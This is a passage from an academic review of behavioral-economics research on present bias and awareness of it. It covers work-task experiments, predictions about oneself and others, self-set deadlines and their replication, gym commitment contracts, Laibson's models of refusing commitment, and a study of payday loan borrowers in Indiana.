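The experimenters offer several wages to measure how strongly a participant responds to pay. Suppose the wage has to quadruple before she will do twice as many tasks. If she chooses 40 tasks in advance but only 32 when the work is due, she is acting as if the wage had dropped to 64 percent of its level, so her β is 0.64. The same drop in work can imply a mild bias or a strong one, depending on how strongly she responds to pay.

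Augenblick and Rabin's estimates suggest that participants in their experiment were almost completely naive about their present bias. Participants chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which implies a β of 0.83. Augenblick and Rabin estimated that participants understood at most 24 percent of this bias, which would put β̂ at about 0.96 or higher. In another version of *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, they used estimates for individual participants and put the share at 9 to 18 percent. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* that Augenblick and Rabin's estimates of β̂ ranged from 1.00 to 1.01.

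The result is more striking because Augenblick and Rabin reminded participants of their predictions before their final choices. Participants who wanted to look consistent or earn the accuracy bonus could have matched their predictions. The size of the bonus varied widely but had no detectable effect on the predictions or the choices.

### Predicting other people

Fedyk (2025), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, used a similar experiment to ask whether people who are naive about their own present bias also fail to expect it in others. She estimated participants' β at 0.82. They believed their own β was 1.03, so they expected no present bias in themselves, but they put other people's at 0.87.

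A 2016 draft by Fedyk describes the experiment, though its figures may differ from the final ones. Participants watched a stream of characters and pressed a key whenever an asterisk appeared. They had one session a week for four weeks, and in each they could choose to do up to 70 one-minute rounds, which paid between 10 and 30 cents each. Fedyk wanted a task that was unpleasant but needed no skill, so that overconfidence about ability would not affect the predictions. Some participants predicted their own future choices, some predicted the average choice of the others, and some did both.

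The 198 people who finished chose an average of 30.03 rounds of work in advance and 26.53 on the day, a drop of 3.5 rounds. Those who predicted their own choices expected a drop of about half a round, which Fedyk could not distinguish from zero. Those who predicted other people's choices expected a drop of 1.3 to 1.5 rounds, less than half the actual drop but clearly above zero. The results were similar whether or not Fedyk paid for accurate predictions, and whether people predicted for themselves, for others or for both.

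Participants entered their predictions beside their choices for the future date. Cerrone and colleagues suggest that this layout may have led people to repeat the same number, which would make them look more naive than they were. However, the two questions about other people also appeared side by side, and participants gave different answers to them. So the layout might exaggerate people's naivete about themselves, but it does not easily explain why they judged themselves and others so differently.

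Fedyk found the same contrast in a classroom at the University of San Francisco. Students had to choose a company to analyse and email their choice to the instructor by 2 April. On the first day of class, in January, 57 students predicted when they would do this, when their classmates would, or both. On average they expected to send the email 22 days before the deadline and their classmates to send it 9 days before. The actual average was 7 days before, and about a quarter of the students missed the deadline. Of those who made both predictions, 58 percent expected to be earlier than their classmates and 12 percent later.

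The students had no financial incentive to answer accurately, and they could have been late for reasons other than present bias. But the survey suggests that people can know how others procrastinate and still not apply that knowledge to themselves. The students had spent years watching classmates hand in work at the last minute, which may be why they predicted their classmates so much better than the laboratory participants predicted one another.

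In the published article, Fedyk also reports that the gap between people's beliefs about themselves and about others is associated with optimism about how much they will enjoy the task and how much time they will have. The same overestimated efficiency complicated the gym evidence, so β̂ may partly measure something other than beliefs about self-control.

### A newer estimate suggests more awareness

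Augenblick and Rabin, and later Fedyk, assumed that a person has the same β, and the same beliefs about it, for work and for money. Cerrone and colleagues designed an experiment that does not need this assumption. It ran online over three consecutive days. Participants received all their pay on the last day, so it was in the future on the first two days and immediate on the third. The work could also be immediate or in the future, so Cerrone and colleagues could estimate present bias for work and for money separately.

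Participants chose how many "jobs" of typing strings of characters to do, from 3 to 13, at between 1 and 9 pence a job. Each job contained one more task than the one before, so 3 jobs meant 6 tasks and 13 jobs meant 91. On average, participants chose 4.17 more tasks (about 14 percent) for a future day than for the same day, but they predicted a difference of 3.09. Depending on the assumptions, the estimates for work range from 0.70 to 0.79 for β and from 0.80 to 0.88 for β̂. For money, the estimates of β range from 0.93 to 1.09 and are statistically indistinguishable from 1.

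Cerrone and colleagues conclude that people are partially sophisticated about work. In their individual analysis, 59 of the 77 participants correctly predicted the direction of their bias. Of these, 39 correctly expected to be present-biased, and 20 correctly expected to lean towards doing more work immediately.

The evidence for partial sophistication is weaker than the estimates suggest. The predicted difference of 3.09 tasks is significantly above zero, which counts against complete naivete. But it is not significantly different from the actual difference of 4.17, so the participants could have been fully sophisticated. The model's estimates are even less precise. The 95 percent confidence interval for β̂ is 0.53 to 1.07 when δ is free to vary and 0.63 to 1.13 when δ is set to 1, and both intervals include full naivete and full sophistication.

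Participants also had little reason to predict carefully. They could earn 20 pence if one of their predictions, chosen at random, was within two jobs of what they later chose, but the average effect that Cerrone and colleagues wanted them to foresee was only half a job. About 87 percent of predictions were close enough to qualify. The researchers kept the bonus small so that people would not use their predictions as commitments.

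Cerrone and colleagues analysed 80 of their 138 recruits. Of the 108 who answered everything, they dropped 7 who gave the same answers throughout, and then 21 whose answers most often broke certain rules of consistency. One rule was that a person should not choose less work for a later day than for an earlier one. People who prefer to get work done immediately break this rule, so dropping these 21 may have made the remaining 80 look more present-biased. The results were very similar with a looser cut-off. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

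Estimates of awareness also depend on how it is measured. A β of 0.70 and a β̂ of 0.80 imply that participants foresee two thirds of their bias, and values of 0.79 and 0.88 imply a little over half. But when Cerrone and colleagues applied Augenblick and Rabin's method for measuring awareness person by person, they found that participants understood only about 26 percent of their present bias, close to Augenblick and Rabin's upper limit of 24 percent.

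### Why the estimates differ

The table brings together the estimates from the four experiments. Ranges show how an estimate changes with the assumptions behind it.

| Experiment | People analysed | Time between sessions | β for work | Believed own β (β̂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | 80 | One week | 0.89 | Not measured |
| Augenblick and Rabin | 100 | About one week | 0.81 to 0.84 | 1.00 to 1.01 |
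| Fedyk | 198 in the draft | One week | 0.82 to 0.86 | 1.03 to 1.05 |
| Cerrone and colleagues | 80 | One day | 0.70 to 0.79 | 0.80 to 0.88 |

All four experiments found present bias over work. Their estimates of β̂ differ, and the most obvious reason is the time between sessions. Cerrone and colleagues asked people to predict what they would do the next day, and people probably had a fair idea of how busy and tired they would be. Augenblick and Rabin asked about dates at least a week away, as did Fedyk. If that is the reason, people may be fairly realistic about tomorrow and still naive about next week. Nobody has yet varied the interval within one experiment of this kind to test this.

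The order of the questions may also matter. In Cerrone and colleagues' experiment, participants chose, did their work for the day, and then predicted, so they were less likely to repeat their choice as their prediction.

Separating work from money probably does not explain why Cerrone and colleagues found more awareness than the earlier studies, which found almost complete naivete. When the team reanalysed its data on the assumption that the two are the same, β was 0.71 and β̂ was 0.74, which made participants look more sophisticated.

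The lower β in the newest study comes more from how β was calculated than from how participants behaved. They chose about 14 percent more tasks for a future day, close to the 10 to 12 percent in Augenblick and Rabin's experiment. As the earlier example of two wage responses showed, the same drop in work implies a lower β when people respond less to pay. Participants also varied widely, which the pooled figure doesn't show. When Cerrone and colleagues estimated β separately for each participant, the median was 0.91, and about a third of participants were not present-biased.

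The samples are small, so chance may account for some of the disagreement. For predictions a week or more ahead, the two experiments that measured β̂ both suggest almost complete naivete about work. For predictions a day ahead, the evidence weakly suggests partial awareness but is too imprecise to rule out complete naivete or complete sophistication.

### Could something other than present bias explain the drop?

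All of these estimates assume that people do less on the day because the work has become immediate. People might also do less because of something they learned after making their plans. Cerrone and colleagues discuss a 2026 paper by Strack and Taubinsky, which shows that if researchers know only which option a person preferred at each date, several accounts of what she learned in between can explain the same choices, including some that involve no present bias.

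Suppose a group of people with no present bias must do a chore on Monday or Tuesday. On Tuesday it will take 10 units of effort. On Monday it will take 6 if a person feels well, which has a 60 percent chance, and 14 if she does not. The average for Monday is 9.2, so everyone plans to do it then. When Monday comes, 40 percent feel unwell and put it off. Nobody switches in the other direction, because nobody had planned to do it on Tuesday. An observer who saw only the plans and the choices might conclude that 40 percent of the group were present-biased.

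Researchers can solve the problem more easily if they know how strongly people prefer one option to the other. Suppose they ask how much each person would pay to do the chore on Monday rather than Tuesday, and a unit of money is worth a unit of effort. In advance, everyone would pay 0.8. On Monday, 60 percent would pay 4 to do it that day and 40 percent would pay 4 to put it off. The average is still 0.8 in favour of Monday because good and bad surprises cancel out. If people had a β of 0.8 and paid on the spot, present bias would move the average to 1.2 in favour of Tuesday.

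Experiments that ask how many tasks people will do at a given wage provide more information than a simple choice between two dates. Uncertainty about how hard the work will feel may even make present bias harder to detect in them. Suppose the work feels three times as hard on a bad day, so a person does 60 tasks on a good day and 20 on a bad one. If good and bad days are equally likely and she has to choose in advance, she goes by the average difficulty and chooses 30. If she chooses on the day, she does 40 on average. When difficulty varies in this way, uncertainty alone would lead people to do more than they had planned, but participants did less.

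This argument assumes that people are right on average about what the day will be like. If they always expect next week to be less busy than it turns out to be, they will choose too many tasks in advance, predict that they will do all of them, and then do fewer. Even if nobody was present-biased, an experimenter would estimate a β below 1 and a β̂ of about 1, as Fedyk did and as Augenblick and Rabin did. Fedyk's finding that naivete goes together with optimism about free time makes this a serious possibility.

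The commitment choices in *Working Over Time* are the best evidence against the view that people mispredict their work only because they overestimate their future free time. Someone who merely expects to have more time next week has no reason to bind herself. Yet the people who most reduced their planned work when the day came were also the most likely to choose commitment, as one would expect if they were present-biased and knew it. But these people are at least partly sophisticated. A fully naive person behaves in these experiments just like someone who is wrong about her free time, so the evidence cannot show that her mistake is about self-control.

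Tiredness is another possible cause of the drop. Augenblick and Rabin found that participants wanted to do 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks if they had just finished some than if they had not yet started. They see this as projection bias, and it can be as large as the effect they attribute to present bias. Zhang (2021), in *Times Are Changing*, randomly varied the state people were in when they made their choices while keeping the delays the same. People's state affected their choices more than the delay did, and estimates of their time preferences differed by up to 44 percent depending on that state.

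Experimenters therefore have to make sure that people are equally tired when they choose for the present and for the future. Augenblick and colleagues had participants do ten tasks of each job before every decision. Fedyk randomly assigned each participant a warm-up of 5, 10 or 15 rounds so that she could account for its effect. These precautions make tiredness an unlikely explanation for the whole drop, but Zhang's result shows how much an estimate can change without them.

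### A test that needs no predictions

Freeman's test, introduced earlier with the four Saturdays, uses the timing of a task instead of asking people what they will do. It comes from *Revealing Naïveté and Sophistication from Procrastination and Preproperation*. Suppose a person with a β of 0.7 must do a set of chores once. She has 16 chores if she does them on the first day, 20 on the second and 25 on the third. The table shows when she does them, depending on which days are available.

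| Days available | Naive person | Sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Day 2 | Day 2 |
| 2 and 3 | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| 1 and 3 | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Day 3 | Day 1 |

With only two days to choose from, she does not need to predict her own behavior, because if she waits she has to do the chores on the later day. The first three rows are therefore the same for both types. When all three days are available, the naive person waits on the first day because 20 chores tomorrow feel like 14, which is fewer than the 16 she could do now. On the second day she waits again, because 25 chores tomorrow feel like 17.5, which is fewer than 20. She ends up doing the chores on the third day, but without the second day as an option she would have done them on the first. The sophisticated person knows she would wait again on the second day, so she compares 16 chores now with 25 on the third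 day, which feel like 17.5, and does them at once. If the third day were not available, she would have waited until the second.

A researcher can therefore use people's choices to tell the types apart, without worrying about whether they answer honestly or try to live up to their predictions. But the test only shows whether β̂ is above or below some value. With these numbers, anyone who believes her β is above 0.8 behaves like the fully naive person. The test also works only for people whose β is in a certain range, here between 0.64 and 0.8, so an experimenter has to offer several schedules.

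Researchers at Simon Fraser University tried this with 82 people over four days. The chores were transcription tasks like those in *Working Over Time*, and participants received 25 Canadian dollars for completing everything. They had to log in and do one chore every day regardless, so finishing early did not save them from coming back.

Most participants did not procrastinate. Given a choice between two days, they did the chores on the earlier day 78 percent of the time, and 52 percent of the time even when waiting would have meant fewer chores. Fifty of the 82 were time-consistent in every test. The β-δ model could fit these choices only with a β above 1, which would mean that people give immediate effort less weight than future effort.

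This does not necessarily contradict the other experiments. Of the 50 consistent people, 29 always did the chores on the first day if they could, however many more chores that involved. A person who badly wants to finish a task may also be present-biased, but the test does not detect the bias because her wish to finish outweighs it. The researchers suggest that people may dislike having a task still to do, whatever its size, or may like to get started. Neither feeling would matter as much in the experiments on β̂, where participants chose how much to do in each session and had to come back for more whatever they chose.

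Present bias over work therefore seems to depend on the kind of work. The estimates of around 0.8 come from work that people can do in larger or smaller amounts, such as typing, and may not apply to a one-time chore. Because so few participants in the Simon Fraser experiment changed their minds about when to work, the researchers could learn little about whether people foresee such changes. Freeman's test still needs to be tried on a task that most people put off.

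## Do self-imposed deadlines show that people know they procrastinate?

A person who expects no lapse has no use for a commitment device, so economists often treat demand for one as a sign of sophistication. Coursework is a natural place to test this because most people put it off. Suppose a student can hand in a paper at any time until the end of term, and her teacher offers her an earlier deadline with a penalty for missing it. She could hand the paper in early without the deadline, and with it she could lose marks if she falls ill. If she accepts it anyway, she seems to expect that she would otherwise put the paper off.

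Even if this reasoning is right, it shows only that she expects some present bias. A student who foresees a small part of her bias and one who foresees all of it may both accept a deadline. To tell them apart, a researcher must also know whether the deadline each one chose was strict enough.

### Course papers and proofreading

In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) first studied 28 students in a 14-week course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each student had to write three short papers and announce in advance a binding deadline for each. On average they chose dates 33, 20 and 10 days before the last day of class. They might simply have wanted to spread their work evenly, so Ariely and Wertenbroch gave 22 other students only one paper. On average, these students chose a date almost 42 days before the end of the course.

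The first main study involved 99 professionals in two classes of an executive course. Each of the 51 students in one class set their own deadlines for three papers and lost 1 percent of a paper's grade for each day it was late. The 48 students in the other class had a deadline at the end of each third of the course. The instructor gave no grades or feedback until the course was over, so handing a paper in early brought no advantage. A student who expected no trouble with procrastination would have chosen the last day for all three papers, but only 27 percent did.

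The class with imposed deadlines averaged 88.8 on the papers, compared with 85.7 for the class that set its own. It also scored higher on a final project due on the last day, 86 to 77. When Ariely and Wertenbroch looked only at students who had spaced their own deadlines roughly evenly, the gap in grades shrank by 59 percent and was no longer significant. They concluded that students knew they needed deadlines but often set them badly.

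Ariely and Wertenbroch's study cannot show whether setting one's own deadlines is better than having only a final deadline, because neither class had only a final deadline. They also assigned whole classes to the two conditions, so any other difference between the classes could have affected the grades.

The second study addressed both problems. Sixty students each proofread three meaningless computer-generated academic texts, each with 100 planted errors. They earned 10 cents for every error they found and lost $1 for every day a text was late. Ariely and Wertenbroch randomly assigned each student weekly deadlines, a single deadline after three weeks, or deadlines of the student's own choosing. Those with weekly deadlines found the most errors, were the least late and earned the most. Those who set their own came second, and those with only the final deadline did worst.

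Ariely and Wertenbroch describe this as imperfect sophistication, or partial naivete. They acknowledge that people might set poor deadlines because they misjudge themselves, find it hard to work out good dates, or deliberately keep some flexibility. Only the first of these is naivete. Ariely and Wertenbroch also judge deadlines by the work people produce. Proofreaders with weekly deadlines did the best work, but they liked the texts least and reported spending 84 minutes on them, compared with 51 minutes for those with only a final deadline. People who chose looser deadlines may have preferred to spend less time on the nonsense texts.

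### Do the deadlines help?

In *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2019) paid students at New York University to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 made-up words. Some had one week to do one list for $20, and others had two weeks to do three lists for $15 each. Unlike Ariely and Wertenbroch's students, they earned nothing for late lists.

Many still chose to set early deadlines. About 31 percent of those with one list did so, and between 33 and 62 percent of those with three lists set one for the first list, depending on the session. Students who were busier at the end of the semester set fewer and looser deadlines. But the deadlines did not help them finish more work. Students with three lists completed 47 percent of them if they had only a final deadline, 41 percent if the researchers imposed evenly spaced deadlines, and 37 percent if they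 could set their own. The difference between 47 and 37 percent is statistically significant. With a single list, students who could set a deadline completed more (57 percent compared with 46), but the difference could be due to chance.

Bisin and Hyndman think deadlines hurt because the task was easier to get wrong than students expected. The software showed that a list contained a mistake but not where it was. Students who started a few hours before a deadline succeeded less than half the time, while those who started at least a week ahead succeeded at least 70 percent of the time. Of those who gave up on the first list, 92 percent never tried the second. Beforehand, students estimated their chance of finishing all three lists at 83 to 90 percent on average, but no more than 38 percent in any group finished the third. So they also misjudged the task, and an early deadline left them less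 time to recover from misjudging it.

Bisin and Hyndman used survey answers, such as how conscientious a student considered herself, to predict each student's chance of setting a deadline, and they classified students with a chance above 50 percent as present-biased. These students were slower than the others when they had one list but no slower when they had three. Bisin and Hyndman infer that having several similar tasks prompted the students to control themselves, which the students had not foreseen when they asked for deadlines. The researchers call this partial naivete, but the students expected more present bias than they went on to show, which is the opposite of what the term means in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model.

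If that is right, people may set deadlines because they are too pessimistic about themselves. But the method assumes that setting a deadline is a sign of present bias, so it cannot settle the matter. Students who set deadlines also had more assignments, belonged to more clubs and spent more time socializing, so some may have wanted a way to organize a busy fortnight. Bisin and Hyndman doubt this because the deadlines did not improve these students' results, though people can be wrong about what will help them plan. Their evidence that deadlines were not just a substitute for reminders is stronger. In a further session, 31 of 39 students set a deadline when they could also get daily reminders, compared with 6 of 16 when they could not.

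The same two economists, Hyndman and Bisin (2025), later repeated the proofreading study with 124 people at the University of Texas at Dallas, registering their plan before collecting data. Their article, *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, appeared in *Psychological Science* in July 2026. They doubled the payments and penalties and moved the work online, but kept the three deadline conditions. About 93 percent of the participants who could set their own deadlines did so for each of the first two texts, and 89 percent did for the third. But the conditions did not differ significantly in errors found, days late or earnings. An earlier run with 120 people gave the same result.

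The replication was not an exact copy, because the original researchers no longer had their instructions. Many participants did not finish, whereas Ariely and Wertenbroch did not mention any dropouts. But people who reported spending longer on a text found more errors, and those who did well on one text did well on the others, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the missing effect. Hyndman and Bisin also point out that the earnings in the original article do not match its payment rule, under which many participants should have lost money. Ariely told them in 2014 that, as far as he remembered, this had never been a problem.

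| Experiment | Work | People | Share who set an early deadline when they could | How self-set deadlines compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and Wertenbroch, first study | Three course papers | 99 | 73% | Lower grades than with imposed deadlines |
| Ariely and Wertenbroch, second study | Three proofreading tasks | 60 | 100% | Better than one final deadline, worse than weekly ones |
| Bisin and Hyndman, one list | Alphabetizing | 81 | 31% | No significant difference from a final deadline |
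| Bisin and Hyndman, three lists | Alphabetizing | 197 | 33% to 62% for the first list | Fewer lists completed than with a final deadline |
| Hyndman and Bisin | Three proofreading tasks | 124 | 89% to 93%, depending on the text | No significant difference |

The finding that people are willing to set deadlines is therefore much more reliable than the finding that deadlines help them. Hyndman and Bisin also describe an experiment by Burger, Charness and Lynham, who paid students $95 for spending 75 hours in a study room over five weeks. Over 60 percent succeeded when they had only the final deadline, compared with about 40 percent when they also had weekly targets. If deadlines often fail to help, choosing them is weaker evidence that people understand their own procrastination.

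### Paying to go to the gym less

The inference also assumes that people who accept a restriction have thought about what it will do for them. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019), Carrera, Royer and colleagues tested this assumption with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They asked each member to choose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if she went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more, so a person should choose it only if she wants the threat of losing the money to make her go.

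The contract with a target of 8 visits was chosen by 64 percent of people, the 12-visit contract by about 49 percent, and the 16-visit contract by 32 percent. People randomly assigned to the 12-visit contract made about three and a half to four more visits. Researchers have often taken results like these as proof that people know about their present bias.

But Carrera and colleagues also offered participants $80 if they went to the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 percent accepted. A few people might want to exercise less, but nearly half of those who chose the contract for more visits also chose the one for fewer visits with the same threshold, and nobody can want to commit to both. People who took one kind of contract were also more likely to take the other, as would happen if some people tend to accept whatever a researcher offers or have trouble working out what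 a contract is worth.

People had not simply misread the second kind of contract. People who expected to make frequent visits thought they were more likely to meet the terms of the first kind and less likely to meet those of the second. Few people failed the attention checks, and leaving them out hardly changed the results. The second kind was also popular with more than just the people who rarely went, since those who expected to go two or four times more than it allowed were almost as likely to accept it.

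Random mistakes can make commitment look more popular than it is. Suppose 5 percent of people want a contract and everyone has a 10 percent chance of choosing the wrong option. Then 4.5 percent choose the contract because they want it, and another 9.5 percent choose it by mistake. Measured take-up is 14 percent, nearly triple the share who want the contract. Because so few people want it, only 0.5 percent decline it by mistake, which is too few to offset the 9.5 percent.

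Carrera and colleagues counted 33 studies of commitment contracts, of which only 17 mentioned explanations of this kind. The evidence in *Working Over Time* is less vulnerable to them, because the people who chose commitment were also the ones who had cut their planned work the most, which random acceptance would not produce. Carrera and colleagues also cite a study by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, in which data-entry workers' choice of commitment contracts matched other signs of time inconsistency only after the workers had tried the contracts several times. A person's first choice may therefore be weaker evidence of her awareness than a choice she keeps making after experience.

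### How aware were the gym members?

To measure awareness without relying on commitment contracts, Carrera and colleagues asked members how often they would go if they received various payments per visit, and how much each payment was worth to them. Members valued each extra dollar per visit at $1.20 more than their own attendance forecasts could justify, which suggests they wanted an incentive to go. Acland and Levy's participants had shown no sign of this, since they valued coupons no higher than the money they expected to earn from them. Carrera's members expected an extra dollar to bring about 0.67 more visits, so they were willing to pay roughly $1.78 for each added visit.

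The researchers then randomly chose which payment, if any, each member received and recorded her visits. Without a payment, members predicted 11.5 visits over the four weeks and made 7.2. Carrera and colleagues combined the forecasts, valuations and attendance to estimate a β of 0.55 and a β̂ (which they write as β̃) of 0.84. Members thus foresaw about 36 percent of their present bias.

Members behaved as though a visit brought $9.66 of later benefit. In advance, a member would therefore want to go on any day when the effort felt like a cost of less than $9.66. With a β̂ of 0.84, she expects to go when that cost is less than about $8.10, but with a β of 0.55, she actually goes only when it is less than about $5.30.

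These estimates attribute the whole gap between forecasts and attendance to present bias, although members could also have expected too much free time. To defend their interpretation, Carrera and colleagues ran a further experiment in which they showed some members a graph of their own past visits, asked them to estimate their weekly average, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated by about one visit a week. This lowered β̂ from 0.86 to 0.78 but left the estimates of β and of the benefit of a visit almost unchanged. The researchers argue that if the forecasts had been wrong for some other reason, the other two estimates should have moved as well. This is reassuring but indirect, since telling people about past attendance could correct several kinds of optimism at once. Members also received no bonus for accurate forecasts.

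### Why awareness can reduce demand for commitment

People who had seen the graph and the warning signed significantly fewer contracts to go more often, even though they now put a higher value on being pushed to go. If people sign commitment contracts because they know their weaknesses, this group should have signed more. Carrera and colleagues explain the result by the chance that someone who signs a contract will still fail to go often enough.

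Suppose a visit brings a member $10 of later benefit, and she agrees to pay $5, also later, if she doesn't go on a particular day. There is a 40 percent chance that going will feel as bad as losing $2, a 40 percent chance that it will feel as bad as losing $9, and a 20 percent chance that something will come up and make it feel as bad as losing $30. A fully naive member expects to go unless something comes up, with or without the contract. She therefore expects to lose the $5 one time in five, so she expects the contract to cost her $1 on average.

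A sophisticated member with a β of 0.5 knows that the $10 benefit will feel like only $5 when the time comes, so she will go only if the cost is $2. With the contract, going is worth $15, counting the stake she keeps, but that will feel like $7.50, which is still less than $9. The stake would therefore not change what she does, and she would lose it six times out of ten, or $3 on average. Neither woman should sign. But if people judge contracts with some error, the naive one is more likely to sign by mistake, because the contract looks less bad to her. A larger stake would get the sophisticated member to the gym on the $9 days, but she would lose more on the days when she could not go.

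Carrera and colleagues show that this pattern holds for many kinds of uncertainty, as long as there is a reasonable chance that going won't be worth it. Awareness of their present bias can then make people more cautious about contracts that only penalize them. In their data, take-up was almost unrelated to members' estimated β or β̂, and the most over-optimistic members were more likely to sign.

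The researchers estimate that the contracts also left people worse off. Of the people who signed up for 12 visits, 35 percent missed the target and lost the $80. Judged by their long-run preferences, people who took this contract lost an average of $18.69 each, even counting the health benefits of the extra exercise. Paying everyone $1.90 per visit would have raised average attendance just as much, with a greater overall benefit. Carrera and colleagues note that other contracts might do better, and that people may think harder when more money is at stake. The $80 was also the researchers' money, and in other studies fewer people accept such contracts when they have to risk their own.

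### Why a sophisticated person may refuse a deadline

Commitment contracts are rare outside experiments. In *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, Laibson (2015) notes that few have appeared on the market without the involvement of behavioral economists or their students. He argues that even people who know they procrastinate may avoid deadlines, because a deadline that stops them from procrastinating also stops them from waiting for a convenient day.

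In his main example, a person with a β of 0.7 has to do a job that takes about an hour. The effort costs her $20 on average but anywhere from $0 to $40 on a given day, and she learns each day's cost only that morning. Every day she delays costs her another $5, roughly what a household with an income of about $60,000 loses each day by not joining a retirement plan with employer contributions. She can either stay free to choose the day or bind herself to do the job on the first day, whatever the effort costs.

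With these numbers, his model predicts that if she is sophisticated and free to choose, she does the job on the first day when the effort costs less than about $14.70. Her average cost, including both effort and delay, is about $16. A time-consistent person would wait for a day when the effort costs less than $20 and pay about $15 on average, so her present bias costs her only about $1. Binding herself to the first day would cost an average of $20, so she refuses the deadline even though she knows exactly how present-biased she is.

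In this example, she would want the deadline if each day of delay cost more, between about $11 and $37. Above that range she would do the job at once anyway. But the deadline is never worth more than about $2 to her, so she would turn down a contract that costs $5 in money and trouble. Someone with the same β who believes it is 0.85 would want the deadline only if delay cost between about $15 and $27 a day, and would never value it at more than 50 cents.

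These small sums may help explain why hardly anyone in *Working Over Time* would pay more than $0.25 for commitment. But the figures depend on how unpredictable the effort is. If the job were equally unpleasant every day, there would be no good day to wait for, and a deadline would do much less harm. Laibson thinks demand for commitment appears only under special conditions, and that partial naivete explains only part of its absence.

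Naive people can also end up with restrictions they did not seek. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, suggests that people often choose organizations by how well their members have done in the past, without working out why. A naive person may join a firm with strict deadlines because its employees seem to do well, even if she thinks she does not need the deadlines. Her choice would look like a demand for commitment to anyone who saw only that she accepted them.

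### Commitments that are too weak

Partial naivete can be worse than full naivete when a person is aware enough to want a commitment device but not aware enough to choose an effective one. Suppose a task takes 10 units of effort now and brings a reward of 12 later. A woman with a β of 0.6 believes that her β is 0.8, and she can set a fine, payable later, for not doing the task. Without a fine, she expects the reward to feel like 9.6, which is less than the effort, so she expects not to do the task. With a fine of 1, doing the task would bring the reward and avoid the fine, for a total of 13. She expects that total to feel like 10.4, so she sets the fine and expects to do the task.

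When the day comes, the 13 feels like only 7.8, so she skips the task and pays the fine. A sophisticated person would have known that she needed a fine of at least 4.7. With a fine of 5, she would have done the task and paid nothing. A fully naive person would have set no fine and lost only the reward.

*When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John's field experiment with savings contracts, found that partially naive people were more likely to choose weak commitment devices and later default on them, according to Bisin and Hyndman. Carrera and colleagues cite a study of preventive health care in which Bai, Handel, Miguel and Rao concluded that many people were partially naive and that commitment contracts probably left them worse off. A person who sets a deadline that does not work may therefore know that she procrastinates but still be mostly wrong about how much.

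### Comparing the choice with what follows

A test of awareness has to compare what a person expects to do with what she later does. *Behavioural Characterizations of Naivete for Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Ahn, Iijima and colleagues, 2019) proposes one that does not depend on the β-δ formula. It uses her choices between menus, which are sets of options from which she will pick later. The test compares how much she values a menu in advance with how much she values, at that same time, being limited to the option she will in fact pick from it. If she values them equally, she is sophisticated. If she prefers the menu, she is naive, because she expects to choose better than she will.

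Suppose that on Monday a woman would pay $10 for a voucher for a salad on Friday and $4 for one for a burger. A third, flexible voucher lets her choose on Friday, when she will take the burger. On Monday, the flexible voucher is worth $4 to her if she is sophisticated, $10 if she is fully naive, and $7 if she thinks she has an even chance of choosing the salad. The sophisticated woman would therefore pay $6 more for the salad-only voucher than for the flexible one, and the woman who is unsure of herself would pay $3 more. If a researcher offered them the salad-only voucher for an extra $1, both would take it. The researcher could learn how they differ only by comparing the value each placed on the flexible voucher with what she ate.

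The test is harder to apply when tastes are unpredictable. A woman may pay more for the third voucher because she does not know how hungry she will be on Friday. She would then look naive, although she only wants flexibility. The same wish for flexibility leads Laibson's sophisticated person to refuse a deadline.

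## Do payday borrowers foresee how often they will borrow again?

A payday loan is a small, expensive loan that the borrower repays in one sum when her next wages arrive, usually about two weeks later. To get one, she needs proof of income and a post-dated check for the loan plus the fee. If she misjudges how soon she will clear the debt, she pays another fee each payday until she does.

*Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) studied borrowers in Indiana. The state caps payday loan fees at 15 percent of the first $250, 13 percent of the next $150 and 10 percent of anything above that, and the main lenders charge the maximum. The fee on the study's average loan of $373 is about $53.

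### What it costs to keep borrowing

A borrower who cannot spare $426 on payday can repay the loan and immediately borrow the same $373 again, paying only the fee out of pocket. If she keeps doing this, she will have paid $160 in fees by the third payday, $267 by the fifth and $374 by the seventh, which is more than she borrowed, and she will still owe the full loan. Indiana makes borrowers wait seven days after five loans in a row, but that is shorter than most people's pay cycle, so it has little effect. In 2017, 80 percent of loans from the lender in the study led to another within eight weeks, and two thirds of repeat loans were for exactly the same amount as the one before.

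Naivete can keep a person in debt longer than she expects. Suppose paying only the fee hurts a borrower by 50 units, and clearing the whole debt hurts by 250, because she has to get through two weeks on what is left of her wages. She weights future hurt by β = 0.75. Renewing today and clearing the debt next payday feels like 50 + 0.75 × 250 = 237.5, which is less than 250, so she renews. If she is naive, she expects to compare 250 with 50 + 250 = 300 next payday and clear the debt then, but when the day comes she makes the same calculation as before and renews again. A sophisticated borrower sees that a delay of two paydays feels like 50 + 0.75 × (50 + 250) = 275, which is worse than clearing the debt now, so she renews at most once.

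Repeat borrowing alone does not show that anyone made a mistake. American Banker's *Payday Loans Fail to Work as Advertised* describes a Pew survey in which the average loan required a repayment of more than $400 in two weeks, while the average borrower could afford $50, about enough to cover the fee. A borrower in this position may know from the start that she will renew many times and still prefer the loan to an unpaid bill. To find out whether borrowers are naive, researchers have to know what they expected.

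### Asking borrowers at the store

Between January and March 2019, recruiters in 41 of the lender's Indiana stores asked customers to take a survey on a tablet just before or after they took out a loan. The first substantive question was how likely they were to take out another payday loan, from any lender, in the next eight weeks. They answered in steps of 10 percentage points. State law requires lenders to report every loan to a central database, so Allcott and colleagues could check whether each person borrowed again.

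Borrowers received no bonus for accurate forecasts. With a bonus, a borrower who wanted to borrow less might have deliberately given a low forecast so that she had a financial reason to meet it. Of the 2,122 people who finished the survey, the analysis covers the 1,205 who passed the attention and comprehension checks and gave consistent answers. Including the others made little difference to the forecasts' accuracy.

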